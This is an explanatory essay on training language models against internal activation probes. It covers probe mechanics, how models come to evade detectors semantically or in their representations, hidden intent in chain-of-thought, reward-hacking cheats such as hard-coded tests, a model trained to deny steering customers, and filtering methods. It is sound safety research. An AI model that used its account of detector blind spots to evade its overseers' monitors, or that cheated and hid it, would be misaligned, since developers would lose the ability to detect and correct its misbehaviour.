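# Using Internal Detectors in Training Without Rewarding Low Detector Scores

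## Internal detectors and the danger of rewarding a low score

An internal detector is a classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to score it for some property, such as lying, making an error or cheating at a task. Developers can use one to monitor a finished model or to help train a model. If training rewards the model for a low score, the model may become more honest, or it may learn to lie in ways the detector misses, and the score will be low in either case. Other ways of using a detector in training never reward the score itself. They put less pressure on the model to evade the detector, though it is not obvious how much less.

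### Activations, probes and thresholds

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it passes a list of numbers, often several thousand, through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the numbers. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. They hold much of what the model has computed about the text so far, including information that never appears in its output. A text monitor, usually a second language model that reads only what the first one wrote, has no access to them.

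Most internal detectors are probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations without changing the model. To build one, researchers collect labeled texts (honest and dishonest answers, say), run the model over each text, and save the activations at a chosen layer and token. The simplest probe is linear. It computes a score *s = w · h + b*, where *h* is the list of activations, *w* holds one weight for each number in the list, and *b* is a constant. The standard fitting method, logistic regression, picks *w* and *b* so that the dishonest examples score high and the honest ones low. An even cruder method, one of the baselines in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), subtracts the average activations of the honest examples from those of the dishonest ones and uses the difference as *w*. In both methods, *w* is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a text's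 activations lie along that direction.

The training texts can be very simple. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes for Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, on true and false factual statements about things like the size of the blue whale, then tested them on ten datasets of more complex deception. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) instead assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 different kinds. In most of them, someone asks the model a follow-up question, such as whether it answered accurately, and the probe reads the activations around its reply. The researchers target knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes to be false. This is narrower than the everyday sense of deception because it excludes misleading answers made up entirely of true statements.

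A probe gives each case a score, and someone has to choose the threshold past which a score counts as alarming. The probe flags a case when its score passes that threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad cases that the probe flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Suppose a developer runs a probe over 10,000 attempts at some task, of which 200 contain a lie, and sets the threshold so that the true positive rate is 60% and the false positive rate is 1%. The probe flags 120 of the lies. It also flags 98 of the 9,800 honest attempts, so nearly half of the 218 flags are false alarms despite the low false positive rate. If the developer discards everything flagged, the share of lies in what remains drops from 2% to about 0.8%, but the probe scored all 80 remaining lies as honest.

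Papers often report a different figure, the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still have a poor TPR at the threshold a developer would want. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, the probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the bad trajectories at an FPR of 2% and 18.9% at an FPR of 1%. Those false positive rates are per turn of the agent, so a long episode has many chances of a false alarm.

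The best probes now perform well. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested theirs on SHADE-Arena, in which an agent carries out a hidden side task along with its assigned one. Their probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the strongest text monitor that saw only the agent's actions. At a 1% false positive rate, their best probe on the large open model Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor built on Kimi K3, another large model. They set each threshold on the test data, which somewhat inflates the results for all the detectors, and they expect false positives to be a problem in realistic deployment.

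In one experiment, researchers trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, while behaving normally towards free-tier customers. At a false positive rate of 2%, a probe caught 94% of the denials made to enterprise customers but only 2% of those made to free-tier customers. The researchers suggest that the model does not "believe" it has the goal when it is in its free-tier role. A probe reads what the model represents at that moment, which may not include how it was trained.

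### Three ways of training a model

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The developer supplies prompts with finished responses, and training adjusts the model's weights to make each token of those responses more probable, given the tokens before it. The model learns to imitate whatever the dataset contains. The model in training, seen as a distribution over possible responses, is called the policy. Because the responses usually exist before training begins, supervised fine-tuning is normally off-policy, which means the model learns from text that it did not produce in its current state.

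Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, usually from a dataset prepared in advance. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. It measures both probabilities against those of a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and a coefficient sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. Because only the comparison within a pair matters, the choice of which response to prefer determines what the model learns.

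In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common variant, has the current model attempt the same task several times. Each attempt is called an episode or rollout, and a grader gives it a reward. GRPO then computes each episode's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts earn 1, 1, 1 and 0, the three successes each get an advantage of about +0.58 and the failure gets about −1.73. Training makes the tokens in episodes with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens in episodes with a negative advantage less probable. The updated model then makes fresh attempts, which is why this is called on-policy training. A trick that turns up once by chance and earns a good reward will therefore turn up more often in the next round. To limit how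 far such discoveries can move the model, developers commonly add KL regularization, a penalty for moving far from the reference model's distribution over responses.

The most obvious way to use a detector in training is to subtract its score from each episode's reward, or add the score to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Both are forms of direct reward, because they reward low scores in themselves.

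### How a model can come to evade a detector

Two different things can go wrong under direct reward.

In semantic evasion, the model evades the probe by changing the text it writes. For example, a coding model that cheats by hard-coding the answers to tests might start describing the hard-coded table as a sensible optimization, in language that doesn't trigger the probe. The model's inner workings need not change for this to happen. If a researcher ran the new text through the original, untrained model, the probe would miss the cheating there too.

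In representation evasion, the model still writes text that the probe would once have flagged, but its activations have shifted while the probe's weights still point in the old direction, so the probe no longer flags the text. Running the same text through the original model would trigger the flag. Activations also shift without any influence from the detector, because any training changes a model's weights, so a missed flag of this kind does not prove that the detector caused the shift.

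A fresh probe trained on the new model's activations may well restore detection after representation evasion, but after semantic evasion it may do no better than the old probe if the text has come to resemble honest work closely enough. Neither kind of evasion requires the model to plan anything, because training reinforces whatever scored well.

### The case against direct reward

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, raised this objection in 2022, before most of the experiments. He argued that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," because training against a detector of bad thoughts favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect as well as better thoughts.

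Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He says developers should train only on an AI's output, never on the method the AI used to produce it or on the results of analysing that method. People use such analysis to find out when a model is misbehaving, and he warns that if you train on it, you "will rapidly lose your ability to know what is going on." He adds that the temptation is strong because the numbers improve in the short run and other people bear much of the later harm.

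A low score from a lie detector is evidence of honesty as long as dishonest models tend to score high. Once training has directly pushed the score down, a model that still lies will also tend to score low, so the score hardly distinguishes it from an honest model and the detector no longer serves as an independent check. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) argues that even if the model is misaligned, one would no longer expect this particular test to show it.

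Early evidence came from models' written reasoning rather than their activations. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model under enough pressure from a monitor of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, learned to hide its intent there and kept cheating. This result shaped the debate that followed. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended that developers prefer, other things equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice". Leaving the reasoning out of the reward does not fully protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) found that training on outputs alone can produce reasoning that looks safe and hides bad behaviour, partly because a model that learns to give safe-looking answers also starts to write safe-looking reasoning before them.

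It is still hard to say how little pressure is harmless. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that graders had seen the chain of thought in some training runs of released models, against its own policy. It reported no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research mostly agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The reviewer judged that the analysis removed about 80% of the added worry, and illustrated the rest with a hypothetical model that mentions a dangerous goal in one affected episode out of a thousand. If the grader marked down only those episodes, the model could stop mentioning the goal while every general measure of monitorability stayed flat. Probes raise the same problem, since a detector may keep its average accuracy but fail on the rare cases it was built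 to catch.

### Replies to the rule

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects to treating the rule as settled in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He points out that all training optimizes some proxy for what developers want. By convention, developers accept this for a model's behaviour and avoid it for the chain of thought, and hardly anyone tries it on the internals. Nanda sees no principled reason to draw the lines there, and thinks the answer "depends on empirical facts we don't yet know." Some goals may also be easier to state in terms of internals than behaviour, such as that a model should not do the right thing only because it knows someone is watching.

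Nanda also argues that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, generally finds whichever solution is easiest to reach. If the only way to do well at a task is to break the detector, then the detector has to be very robust. If there is also an honest way to do well, breaking the detector only has to be harder than that, which is much easier to achieve. This seems right as far as it goes, and it shifts attention from the detector to how easily this model can succeed on these problems without cheating. Nanda is warier of retraining the probe every hundred steps or so. Retraining would probably make the method work better, but it might teach the model to have representations that no probe can read. If the probe is frozen during training, it may still be possible to train another one afterward.

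Nanda also doubted, in February 2026, that there was much to protect. He wrote that he did not trust any existing lie detector and that the use of interpretability in auditing was still experimental. The October results of Hollinsworth and colleagues weaken that point. They make detectors more attractive as training signals, but they also mean that developers would lose more if training spoiled them.

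In the comments, Bronson Schoen countered that developers most need a held-out detector, one they use neither in training nor in choosing between models. Developers who train against bad behaviour can still check the chain of thought for signs of it, and then the internals. If they train against the internals too, they have nothing further to check, and if the bad behaviour has disappeared, the obvious possibility is that the internals now conceal it. Schoen also expects companies to get the burden of proof backwards by adopting any useful method until someone shows that it causes concealment.

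Nanda answered that "internals" is a large category. A linear probe might fail where a non-linear one still works, and a probe for one concept might break while probes for others survive. On the burden of proof, he thought outside researchers could easily run the experiments even if a company did not. Either could be right on the main point, depending on how much two detectors reading the same activations fail together, which neither had measured. If they mostly fail together, training against one could remove what Schoen considered the last place to look. If they mostly fail separately, a developer can use one in training and keep the other for detection.

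In *(highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Steven Byrnes accepts that the straightforward method is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models. He defends a much narrower version for systems built more like a brain, with beliefs and desires in separate parts that learn in separate ways. A person feels for a friend who is suffering far away, so the brain's reward must respond somehow to what the person believes, yet that reward does not directly rewrite the belief. In such a design, the detector would read the beliefs but its output would train only the desires, so no gradient would push the beliefs to become unreadable.

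Byrnes narrowed the claim further in a correction added on 13 February. A system might already have two deceptive plans available, one that triggers the alarm and one that does not. The design does not create the second plan, but if the system happens to try it, the reward will make it more frequent. Separating beliefs from desires therefore blocks one route to evasion, but the reward can still favour evasive behaviours the system already has. Language models lack even this partial protection because they do not separate beliefs from desires.

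*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* treats the dispute as a problem of allocation. Developers have a limited number of measures that stand in for good behaviour, and they should decide which to train on and which to hold out, so that an independent measure remains at the end. A held-out measure is more useful the less its failures correlate with those of the measures used in training. If a second probe, fitted to the same data at a neighbouring layer, has the same blind spots as the first, it will miss the same lies even though it was never used in training. This is the most workable of the positions, but it is demanding, because a developer has to know something about how these failures correlate before relying on a held-out measure.

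### Uses that do not reward the score

The same essay lists things a developer can do once a detector has flagged something, and its author thinks most of them are less bad than a penalty, which "seems pretty likely to teach hard-to-detect misbehavior." Five uses matter here. Filtering removes flagged examples from a fixed dataset before training starts. Screening drops flagged episodes from the update during reinforcement learning. A developer can also send flagged cases to people, who decide what happens next, or use the detector to discover a bad behaviour and then train on that behaviour by other means. The fifth use is to remove or add an internal direction in the model's activations during training.

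Mowshowitz would not automatically excuse any of these uses. He holds that a developer applies some selection pressure whenever information from a monitor affects any model in any way. He reprints a short fable in which Frog shuts the chain of thought in a box that no gradient can enter, and Toad replies that there is still selection pressure. The 80 lies that survived in the example of the 10,000 attempts create such pressure, because the only lies left in the training data are the kind the probe misses. Each use should therefore be judged by how strongly training still favours what the detector fails to flag over what it flags, and by whether anyone can trust the detector afterwards.

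## How training pressure reaches a detector

A detector's output can shape a model in three ways. A gradient can pass through the detector into the model's weights, so that every update pushes the activations towards a lower score. The detector's flags can also affect which episodes training reinforces, which is a form of selection that needs no gradient through the detector. Finally, developers can compare the detector's readings on several finished runs and keep the run they like best. Filtering and screening work only by selection, so how much pressure they put on the model depends on how strong the selection is and what it favours.

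### Gradients through the detector

Suppose a developer adds the score of a linear probe, *s = w · h + b*, to the loss. Gradient descent adjusts each model weight according to its effect on the score, which by the chain rule runs through the activations *h*. The score falls fastest when *h* moves in the direction −*w*, so each update pushes the activations that way and need not change the text.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues that training against a probe makes it easier for gradient descent to evade the probe than to remove the behaviour it detects. A behaviour such as cheating probably involves mechanisms throughout the network, which take a long time to change. The probe reads a single direction, so a slight rotation of the activations is enough to evade it.

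*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested the gradient route on three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. At each step the model writes fresh responses, and the researchers adjust its weights to reduce

*L = (1/T) Σₜ max(0, 1 + z(hₜ)) + β · KL*

Here *z(hₜ)* is the probe's score at token *t*, positive for harmful text, and *T* is the number of tokens. The first part of the loss is zero once every token scores below −1. The second part is KL regularization on ordinary, harmless requests, with strength β.

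With a frozen probe, training soon moved the model's activations across the probe's boundary, and the model kept complying with harmful requests. When the researchers refitted the probe after each update, harmful compliance fell substantially, though the model rarely refused outright. For example, when asked for a bomb-making tutorial, it explained how to cook a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The same procedure made another model more honest under pressure. In both cases, a new probe trained afterwards could still detect the property about as well as a probe on the original model.

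This experiment counts against Nanda's guess about regular refitting in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, at least for fairly small models and short fine-tuning runs. It also confirms the older worry about frozen probes, the kind developers are most likely to have.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) compared using a probe to select responses with training through the probe's gradient. In the selection method, the probe only decided which of two responses counted as preferred in DPO. Held-out probes stayed accurate on the resulting model, whereas their accuracy dropped severely after DPO with labels from an ordinary toxicity classifier. The researchers found no such advantage when they ran the gradient through the probe during supervised fine-tuning. They do not know why the two methods differ, but an obvious possible explanation is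 the way each one uses the probe.

### Why a score in the reward sends no gradient through the detector

Let *π(y)* be the probability that the policy produces response *y*, and *R(y)* the reward for it. The average reward is the sum of *π(y)R(y)* over all responses. To raise it, training needs the gradient of that sum with respect to the model's weights. Because *∇π = π ∇ log π*, the gradient equals the average of *R(y) ∇ log π(y)* over responses that the model itself samples. With *N* sampled episodes, and advantages in place of raw rewards, the update is

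*g = (1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ)*

The term *∇ log π(yᵢ)* is the direction of weight change that most quickly makes episode *i* more probable. The advantage *Aᵢ* is a single number that sets how far to move the weights in that direction, or in the opposite direction if *Aᵢ* is negative.

Suppose the developer subtracts a detector's score from the reward. The score changes *Aᵢ*, but the update treats *Aᵢ* as a constant, so it would be the same if a person had read the episode and typed in the same number.

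Something has dropped out of the calculation, though. The detector's score depends on the model's weights in two ways, through the text the model chooses to write and through the activations with which it represents that text. The full gradient of the average score therefore has two terms:

*∇E[s] = E[s ∇ log π(y)] + E[∇s(h(y))]*

Policy-gradient training uses only the first term, while backpropagating through a probe on text the model has already written uses only the second.

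Within a single update, selection acts only on text. While the weights are fixed, the activations are a function of the text, so two identical episodes get identical scores and the reward cannot favour one way of representing the same text over another.

*No, detached linear probes won't save us*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes how much protection detaching the probe offers. It argues that the policy is the whole network, including its activations. Reinforcement learning is designed to optimize things that have no usable gradient, so it should also produce a model that lies undetected, only more slowly than training through the probe's gradient would. The post considers the slowness a drawback, because weaker pressure against the lies that the probe catches gives the model more time to stumble on other kinds.

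One commenter replied with an example that multiplies every matrix the layers use to read the activations by some matrix *A*, and every matrix they use to write to them by the inverse of *A*. The model produces exactly the same text as before, but every direction that a probe might look for has moved. The log-probability of every text stays constant along this change, so the policy gradient has no component along it, however much the change would lower the probe's score.

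The commenter is right about what an update pushes towards, and the construction is hard to circumvent. But it does not keep the detector reliable in the long run, because a lie that the probe misses is still text that training can make more common. Updates made for other reasons also change the activations, and some of those changes may happen to help lies evade the probe.

Another commenter, under Nanda's post, expects that putting a probe's score in the reward would be more harmful than training on a gradient through the probe, because evasion learned by reinforcement might also work against other probes, while backpropagation would most likely teach the model to evade only the probe it was trained on. This is plausible for semantic evasion, which a newly trained probe may also miss.

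Selection alone can raise a probe's score while the model gets worse at its task. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their probe predicted whether a solution was correct, with high scores meaning correct, and had an AUROC of 0.98. They then used the probe's score as the whole reward, without passing any gradient through the probe. Over 100 updates, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%.

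A second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, ended with even lower accuracy. Every response contained at least three of seven stock markers of careful reasoning, such as "step by step", but the arithmetic was usually wrong. In an ordinarily trained model, 15% of responses contained that many markers. After the first run, steering the model along the probe's direction slightly affected accuracy, which it had not done before the run, though the test covered only about a hundred cases.

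This was a harsh test because the reward did not favour correct answers. When Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by an exact checker's output, a wrong answer could get a reward of at most 0.1, and the collapse did not happen.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, got better results using probe scores as the reward. One set of probes flags claims that the model has probably made up, the model proposes corrections or retractions, and other probes grade these. Goodfire runs the probes on a frozen copy of the model, so the trained model can't raise its score by shifting its activations without changing the text. The probes remained usable as monitors after training. It may have helped that the model had an easy honest option, since it could retract any claim it was unsure of.

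### Ten episodes worked through

In this example, a model makes ten attempts at one coding problem. Five fail and receive a reward of 0. Two solve the problem honestly and three pass the tests by cheating, and these five receive a reward of 1 each. The detector flags two of the three cheating attempts. Each advantage below is the attempt's reward minus the group average, without GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation.

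| Treatment | Honest success | Missed cheat | Flagged cheat | Failure | Missed minus flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Flagged cheats lose their reward | +0.7 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| Developer drops flagged cheats | +0.625 | +0.625 | 0 | −0.375 | 0.625 |
| No cheat earns a reward | +0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The last column shows how much more an update reinforces the missed cheat than a flagged one. With no intervention, the difference is zero because training reinforces all three cheats equally. Cheating will therefore spread, but the detector will catch most of it.

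If flagged cheats lose their reward, only three of the ten episodes earn a reward and the average reward falls to 0.3. The missed cheat now has an advantage of +0.7, and the flagged cheats have −0.3. The difference is 1.0, equal to the reward each flagged cheat lost, because the same group average is subtracted from every reward. Any increase in the penalty would widen the gap by the same amount.

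If the developer drops the flagged cheats, eight episodes remain and three of them earn a reward, for an average of 0.375. The missed cheat gets +0.625. The flagged cheats contribute nothing to the update, so training neither encourages nor discourages them directly, and the gap between missed and flagged cheats is 0.625. If the developer instead averages over all ten episodes and then sets the flagged advantages to zero, the gap is 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation increases the gaps to about 1.3 for dropping the flagged cheats and 2.2 for removing their reward, but doesn't change their order.

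Dropping therefore puts less pressure on the detector than removing the reward does, but how much less depends on the task. The gap equals the missed cheat's advantage within the remaining group, which is 1 minus that group's success rate. When 90% of the remaining episodes succeed, the gap is 0.1. When almost none do, it approaches 1, which is as large as it would be under the penalty. This quantifies Nanda's point that a detector needs less robustness when the model has an easy honest way to succeed.

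In the last row, the developer denies the reward to every cheat, perhaps by repairing the tests. The missed cheat then loses its advantage over the flagged ones and becomes less common along with them. This is the only one of the three interventions that treats the missed cheat differently from the honest successes. In the other two, both have the same advantage because the detector doesn't distinguish between them.

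### When a rare miss becomes common

Two actions with the same advantage can grow more likely at different rates. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies a policy that chooses among a few actions, with one adjustable number per action. A softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to add up to 1. The gradient for an action's number is the action's probability times its advantage, so when two actions are equally rewarded, the more common one gets the larger update. In the group of ten, honest success starts out twice as common as the missed cheat and will tend to pull further ahead.

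The main argument in the LessWrong post supposes a probe so good that only one sampled response in 10,000 is a lie that it misses. The post calls even this accuracy absurdly unrealistic. It argues that anyone who thinks reinforcement learning would never exploit something so rare would have to believe that a model without such training could match a trained model's mathematical discoveries, given 10,000 tries. Large training runs sample far more than 10,000 responses, so they will certainly come across the missed lies.

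Whether the missed lies then come to dominate depends on how often the model succeeds honestly. If 20% of responses are honest successes with the same reward, they receive 2,000 times as much reinforcement in the toy model as the missed lies, which make up one in 10,000 responses. If honest successes are just as rare, the two initially receive equal reinforcement. The post's warning therefore applies mainly to problems the model can barely solve, which are the ones on which developers most want reinforcement learning to work.

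Byrnes notes in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* that a plan that only partly evades the detector may earn part of the reward, and that training can progress from there to full evasion. Training can therefore produce full evasion even when it is so rare in the original model that a developer finds none by sampling.

### The size of one selection step

Selection has a natural unit of measurement. Suppose a detector's flags remove some responses and a fraction *p* of the distribution remains. Each remaining response becomes 1/*p* times as probable as before, so that the probabilities still add up to 1. The KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is the average, over the new distribution, of the logarithm of that ratio. The ratio is the same for every response that remains, so the divergence is simply

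*ln(1/p) = −ln p*

The unit is the nat, which is like the bit but uses natural logarithms. Dropping 2% of responses corresponds to 0.02 nats, and dropping half corresponds to 0.69 nats, or one bit.

Population genetics uses the same arithmetic. *Fruit of Preterition*, an essay on the mathematics of evolution, describes natural selection as reweighting a population by fitness and rescaling it. It also gives J. B. S. Haldane's 1957 result that the total selection needed for an adaptation equals its surprisal, −ln *p* for something with probability *p*. By this measure, turning the one-in-10,000 lie into the model's universal behaviour takes 9.2 nats. Flags that drop 2% of responses each round would need more than 450 rounds to provide that much selection, even if all of it favoured that one lie. The task reward also selects, often much more strongly. If half of all episodes succeed, keeping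 only the successes provides 0.69 nats a round.

These figures measure the total amount of selection, not harm to the detector. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* gives an example with 32 episodes, of which an accurate probe flags 16 for cheating. Very few of the other 16 are likely to be cheats that the probe missed. Reinforcing only those 16 applies 0.69 nats of selection, almost all of which reduces cheating. A useless probe that flagged 16 episodes at random would also lead to 0.69 nats of selection, but none of it would reduce cheating.

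In the earlier example of 10,000 attempts, the probe flagged 120 of 200 lies and 98 honest attempts. Discarding the flagged attempts keeps 97.8% of the total and changes the distribution of attempts by a KL divergence of 0.022 nats. The chain rule splits this divergence exactly into three parts. About 0.005 nats come from making lies less common. Another 0.007 come from changing the mix of lies, since only those the probe misses remain. The largest part, 0.010, comes from changing the mix of honest attempts by removing the ones that set off false alarms. Less than a quarter of the divergence therefore comes from the change the developer wanted, even though the share of lies falls by more than half.

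Only the middle part bears directly on evasion, and how much damage it does depends on the model. According to *Training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to*, the outcome depends on how strong the pressure is and how far the model can disguise the relevant features without impairing its own thinking. A linear probe for a surface correlate of lying is easy to evade, while a detector that reads something the model needs in order to lie well might still work after many nats of selection. So far, nobody can tell which kind a probe is by inspecting it.

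Repetition matters more than any single filtering step. If a developer filters a fixed dataset and then runs the same frozen detector over it again, the second pass removes nothing and adds no pressure. In on-policy training, the updated model writes new responses each round and the detector flags some of them, so the pressure accumulates. Dropping 2% of responses in each of 100 rounds adds up to about 2 nats, as much as keeping 13% of them in a single step. This total is idealized, because each update moves the model only part of the way towards the responses that survived, and later updates may undo some of the change.

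Yeung and Ramaswamy ran a strong version of such repeated selection. For each puzzle they sampled eight attempts, kept the four that the probe scored highest and gave the others zero advantage, while the exact checker still set the reward. Keeping half the attempts applies a nominal 0.69 nats of selection per update, and they ran 100 updates. Accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The style of the responses changed more clearly, with the average number of answers per response falling from 1.83 to 0.91, because the probe gave higher scores to attempts that committed early. The model thus learned a habit that the probe scored highly but the reward did not include, though in this case the habit was harmless.

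To follow evasion itself, a developer would have to track, throughout training, the cheating that the detector misses. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. To apply it to missed cheating, someone must first identify those cheats without relying on the detector.

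### A detector used only as a baseline

At the far end of the scale is a use that exerts no selection on average. Policy-gradient methods subtract a baseline from each reward to make the updates less noisy. In the usual leave-one-out version, the baseline for an episode is the average reward of the other episodes in its group. Yeung and Ramaswamy propose to use the average of the probe's scores on those other episodes instead:

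*Aᵢ = rᵢ − bᵢ,* where *bᵢ = (1/(G−1)) Σⱼ vⱼ,* summed over all *j* other than *i*

Here *G* is the group size, *vⱼ* is the probe's score for episode *j*, and *rᵢ* is still the exact checker's verdict.

The proof that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged is short. The baseline adds −*bᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ)* to the update. For a given prompt the model samples its episodes independently, so *bᵢ*, which depends only on the other episodes, is independent of *yᵢ*. The average of the product is then the product of the averages:

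*E[bᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ)] = E[bᵢ] · E[∇ log π(yᵢ)]*

The second factor is zero, because

*E[∇ log π(y)] = Σ π(y) · ∇π(y)/π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0*

Probabilities add up to 1, so changing the weights cannot change their sum. An episode's detector score is not used to compute its own advantage, so a response that fools the detector does not get a higher advantage for it.

Small changes break the guarantee. If the developer averages over the whole group, including episode *i*, the advantage contains the term −*vᵢ/G*. With a lie detector and a group of eight, this term directly rewards low scores at one-eighth strength. Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards also makes the result inexact, because the divisor depends on episode *i*.

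Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for this baseline but did not compare it with ordinary training. They call the construction theoretical and claim no gain in accuracy. Its only possible benefit is a less noisy update, and the ordinary baseline already provides much of that noise reduction. Yeung and Ramaswamy's baseline does nothing to prevent cheating, because on average a flagged cheat has the same weight in the update as one the detector missed, and both still earn their reward.

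## Filtering flagged examples out of a fixed dataset

To filter a dataset, the developer runs every example through a frozen model, usually the checkpoint where training will start, and records the activations at one layer, often averaged over the response tokens. The developer then scores these activations with the probe, removes every example above a threshold (or the few thousand with the highest scores), and trains on the rest. A careful developer also trains one copy of the model on the full dataset and another on a dataset with the same number of examples removed at random, because a smaller dataset can by itself change a model's behaviour.

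### What the filter leaves behind

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 examples, of which 100 are bad, and the probe has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 2%. It flags 80 of the bad examples and 18 of the 900 good ones. Removing all 98 leaves 902 examples, 20 of them bad. The bad share falls from 10% to 2.2%, but the probe missed all 20 of the bad examples that remain.

A model that imitated the full dataset perfectly would give bad responses 10% of the time, and the probe would catch four out of five. A model that imitated the filtered dataset perfectly would give bad responses 2.2% of the time, and the probe might catch none of them. The rate of undetected bad responses would rise only from 2.0% to 2.2%, because filtering adds no bad examples and gives each remaining example only about 11% more weight. But the developer would no longer get the frequent flags that would have shown something was wrong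 with the model.

That is the worst case, which assumes that the 20 missed examples differ in kind from the 80 flagged ones. If the probe missed them because of random noise, a model trained on them would learn ordinary lying at a lower rate, and the probe would still catch about 80% of it. The filtering statistics would be the same in both cases.

In both cases the pressure on the detector is low, because filtering ends before the first update. Training can only make the model imitate texts already in the dataset, so it doesn't reward new kinds of lies that the probe would miss. By the −ln *p* measure, removing 98 of 1,000 examples applies 0.10 nats of selection once. If people or other models wrote the data, the 20 misses result from those writers' habits and the probe's blind spots, not from the model adapting during training.

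Pressure accumulates, as it does in on-policy training, when the developer has the trained model write the next dataset, filters it with the same probe, and trains again. If the probe has an independent 80% chance of catching each bad response, the share of bad responses falls to 2.2%, 0.46% and 0.09% over three rounds. If it always misses the same kind of bad response, the share stays near 2.2% after the first round and rises slowly as false alarms remove honest responses. If the developer also favours responses that score well on the task, lies that help with the task and pass the filter will become more common. The process then differs from dropping episodes during reinforcement learning mainly in how often the model writes new data.

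### Tracing a harmful behaviour to its training data

The most detailed test of probe-based filtering is Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri. They studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and intermediate checkpoints. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused harmful requests. After DPO, it still refused them on their own but often complied when they came with a formatting instruction. For example, both checkpoints always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When "(no more than 50 words)" was added to the request, the DPO checkpoint complied in 95% of samples and the earlier checkpoint in none. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so it is a more realistic test than a deliberately poisoned dataset.

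To build the probe, the researchers collected 150 prompts on which only the later checkpoint complied, and only when the formatting instruction was present. They ran both checkpoints' responses through the earlier checkpoint and averaged the activations at layer 20 over each response. Writing *a(x, y)* for that average on prompt *x* and response *y*, the probe is the mean difference

*b = (1/150) Σₖ [a(xₖ, compliant response) − a(xₖ, refusal)]*

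Each preference pair in the DPO dataset gets a vector of the same form:

*dᵢ = a(xᵢ, accepted response) − a(xᵢ, rejected response)*

The pair's score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors, *b · dᵢ / (‖b‖ ‖dᵢ‖)*, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Subtracting one response from the other cancels much of what they share, such as the topic, and leaves what training on that pair would teach. In the highest-ranked pairs, with scores near 0.59, the accepted response complied with a crude or hurtful request and the rejected one refused. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the accepted response refused and the rejected one complied.

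The dataset held 378,000 pairs. When the researchers removed the 30,000 that the probe ranked highest and repeated DPO from the earlier checkpoint, harmful responses on 120 held-out prompts fell by 63%. The researchers compared the probe with a language model that judged the toxicity of each response, and with a method that used gradients to estimate how far training on each pair would push the model towards the harmful responses. The probe beat both when they removed 30,000 pairs, but did worse than both when they removed the fewest. Filtering did not noticeably affect mathematics or instruction following, but the model refused harmless requests slightly more often.

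Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on the same 30,000 pairs worked better, cutting the behaviour by 78% with a small drop in mathematics performance. It also puts more pressure on the detector. At the start of DPO, every pair pushes the model towards its accepted response with equal weight. A bad pair that the probe misses therefore pushes towards compliance with a weight of 1, while a flagged pair has a weight of 0 after removal and −1 after a swap. Swapping thus doubles the gap between missed and flagged pairs from 1 to 2, and the probe's output determines which response training favours. A false alarm also does more harm after a swap, because training teaches the reverse of a correct preference.

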